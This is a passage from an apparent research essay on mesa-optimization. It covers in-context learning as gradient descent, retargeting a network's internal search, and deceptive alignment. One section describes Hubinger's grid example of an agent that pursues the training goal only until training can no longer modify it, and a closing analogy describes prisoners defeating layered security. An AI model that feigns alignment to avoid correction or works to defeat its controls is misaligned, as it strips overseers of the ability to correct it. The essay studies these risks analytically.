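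*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a very simple case, one layer without softmax and with a particular kind of starting weights. It proves that training converges to one step of gradient descent if the first item of each sequence meets certain statistical conditions. Without those conditions, training generally doesn't converge to plain gradient descent. Even a network that has learned the step may predict badly. For instance, one step isn't enough to recover the right next item when the first items follow a standard normal distribution.

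Whether large language models learn in this way is much less certain. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) objects that a transformer's ability to simulate gradient descent doesn't show that models trained on natural text do so. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work that found only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent, as well as evidence for higher-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers the evidence overwhelming for simple supervised tasks but very limited for more complex ones. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaves like both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour classifier. *Context Collapse* (2026) still presents gradient descent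 as one of two main explanations, the other of which includes the idea that the model infers which task the examples come from.

These alternatives affect the claim of mesa-optimization differently. A higher-order method still minimizes an error, so it would be a different kind of optimizer. A nearest-neighbour method finds the stored example most like the current one and copies its answer, which requires no objective.

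Where the gradient-descent account holds, the network has a clearer objective than any of the path-finding networks. But it ranks settings of an internal model by their prediction error, not actions by their effects. *Two senses of “optimizer”* makes a similar distinction between a computer that solves linear programs and one that also tries to prevent people from turning it off, though the first might be the better solver. Von Oswald's networks resemble the first computer, and they show that a network can optimize internally without having a goal for the outside world.

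Von Oswald and colleagues may also offer a small example of a mismatched objective. They gave a network trained on sequences a different task, in which inputs alternate with their correct answers. The network improved with more examples, but less than it could have. Its early layers join every item to the next one, which was right for the training sequences. In the new task, this also joins each answer to the unrelated input that follows, so n examples produce n − 1 meaningless pairs. The network then fits all the pairs, good and bad. The paper describes this only as a source of error, but one could also say that the network, which does no planning, competently optimizes an objective that no longer suits the task.

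### Good behaviour until training ends

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a mesa-optimizer that does well on the training objective only because training would otherwise modify it. In their example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid for five episodes. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can modify the agent after each of the first two episodes, but not later. If the agent goes to B in either of them, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both, it can go to B in the remaining three.

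"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The agent's objective must extend across parameter updates, because otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting to pursue it. The agent must model both the fact that training selects it for a particular objective and what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

Path-finding provides none of these. The graph networks receive a list of edges, a start and a goal, but no information about training, and each output concerns only that graph. The Sokoban agent plans up to 50 moves ahead, but only within one level, and nobody has found any sign that it represents later levels or changes to its own weights. Planning further ahead would matter only if the agent's objective also covered what happens after a weight update.

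Language models are closer to meeting the condition about knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an agent could learn about its situation from ordinary data, such as news about AI given to a model that forecasts technology stocks. The text used to train language models contains plenty of such data. But choosing "rabbit" before writing a line isn't evidence of a long-range objective, since the model only has to keep that choice until the end of the line.

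This argument probably depends more on flexible reasoning than the others. Training can produce a heuristic like "go to the nearest key" by rewarding it, but it can't directly reward going to B after training has ended, because no training episode includes that situation. The agent would have to work out the advantage of waiting, or carry the behaviour over from something else it had learned. Hubinger and colleagues similarly think an agent would have difficulty discovering through trial and error that the threat of modification can end, and expect it to need abstract reasoning or a suitable prior expectation.

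### Giving the search a new goal

Internal search might also make a system easier to align. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth suggests that researchers with very good interpretability tools could "just retarget the search". They would find the model's general search process and the model's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then connect the two. This would remove the inner alignment problem, because researchers would set the internal objective directly.

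The proposal assumes that the model has a suitable concept and a search process that accepts different goals. Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption could fail, and that people would still have to choose the right target. He doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that even if a model has concepts for the things people care about, those concepts may be very fuzzy.

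The objection most relevant to the six cases is that a search procedure's heuristic may be specific to its goal. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that A* would then need a new heuristic as well as a new goal. Wentworth replied that a search process can generate heuristics by ignoring some constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works for any goal. Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample, because its search could aim at owning as many pawns as possible, but its evaluation rules and endgame tables are about winning and would be of little use.

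The Sokoban agent supports Wentworth's point within narrow limits. Its kernels encode how boxes move and where walls block them, information that is useful for any target square. It has no apparent way to accept a different type of goal, such as keeping boxes away from targets. Leela's network looks more like the Stockfish example. The attention heads that follow piece movements might serve other goals, but the network's preference for safe positions developed because it helps win games.

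Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku come fairly close to retargeting in practice. Injecting "green" replaced the word the model was writing towards but not the larger aim of writing a couplet, which the unrhymed line failed to meet. In the comments, Wentworth says that a search process may call itself to solve subproblems, and that researchers should change only the outermost goal. They would first have to determine which of the goals they find is the outermost.

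To retarget a network, researchers must be able to separate its goal from the rest of the computation. Finding search in the network is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The Sokoban agent searches, but its general type of goal is built into the same weights that compare its routes. Researchers found no search in the tree network, yet its goal can be replaced.

### What partial search is enough for

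A network's objective can differ from the training objective even if its procedure only resembles search, provided that something in the network ranks options. A network can competently pursue a wrong goal with even less structure, as the keys-and-chests example shows, but the danger depends on how far its competence extends.

The compactness argument is weaker because it predicts general programs that keep working on new instances, while the trained networks mostly have procedures that fit their training range. Deceptive alignment requires an agent to compare what happens before and after training, so it is also less likely if a network only makes local comparisons, like those between directions on a Sokoban square. The case for retargeting depends on whether the goal is separable, which researchers have to check in each network.

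A commenter on Barnett's post used an analogy of three prisoners to warn against dismissing systems that search only some of the time. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would leave only if she found an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends the other hour working on an escape plan. Five layers of security that each work 90% of the time would hold Carol with a probability of 99.999%, but Alice or Bob would find a way to make all five fail at once. For the prison's architect, Bob is therefore much more like Alice than Carol.

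The analogy is a good reason not to measure danger by how much of a system's behaviour comes from search. But Bob can think about anything during his hour, including the guards and the locks. Leela's network looks ahead in many positions, though its lookahead can only cover chess moves.
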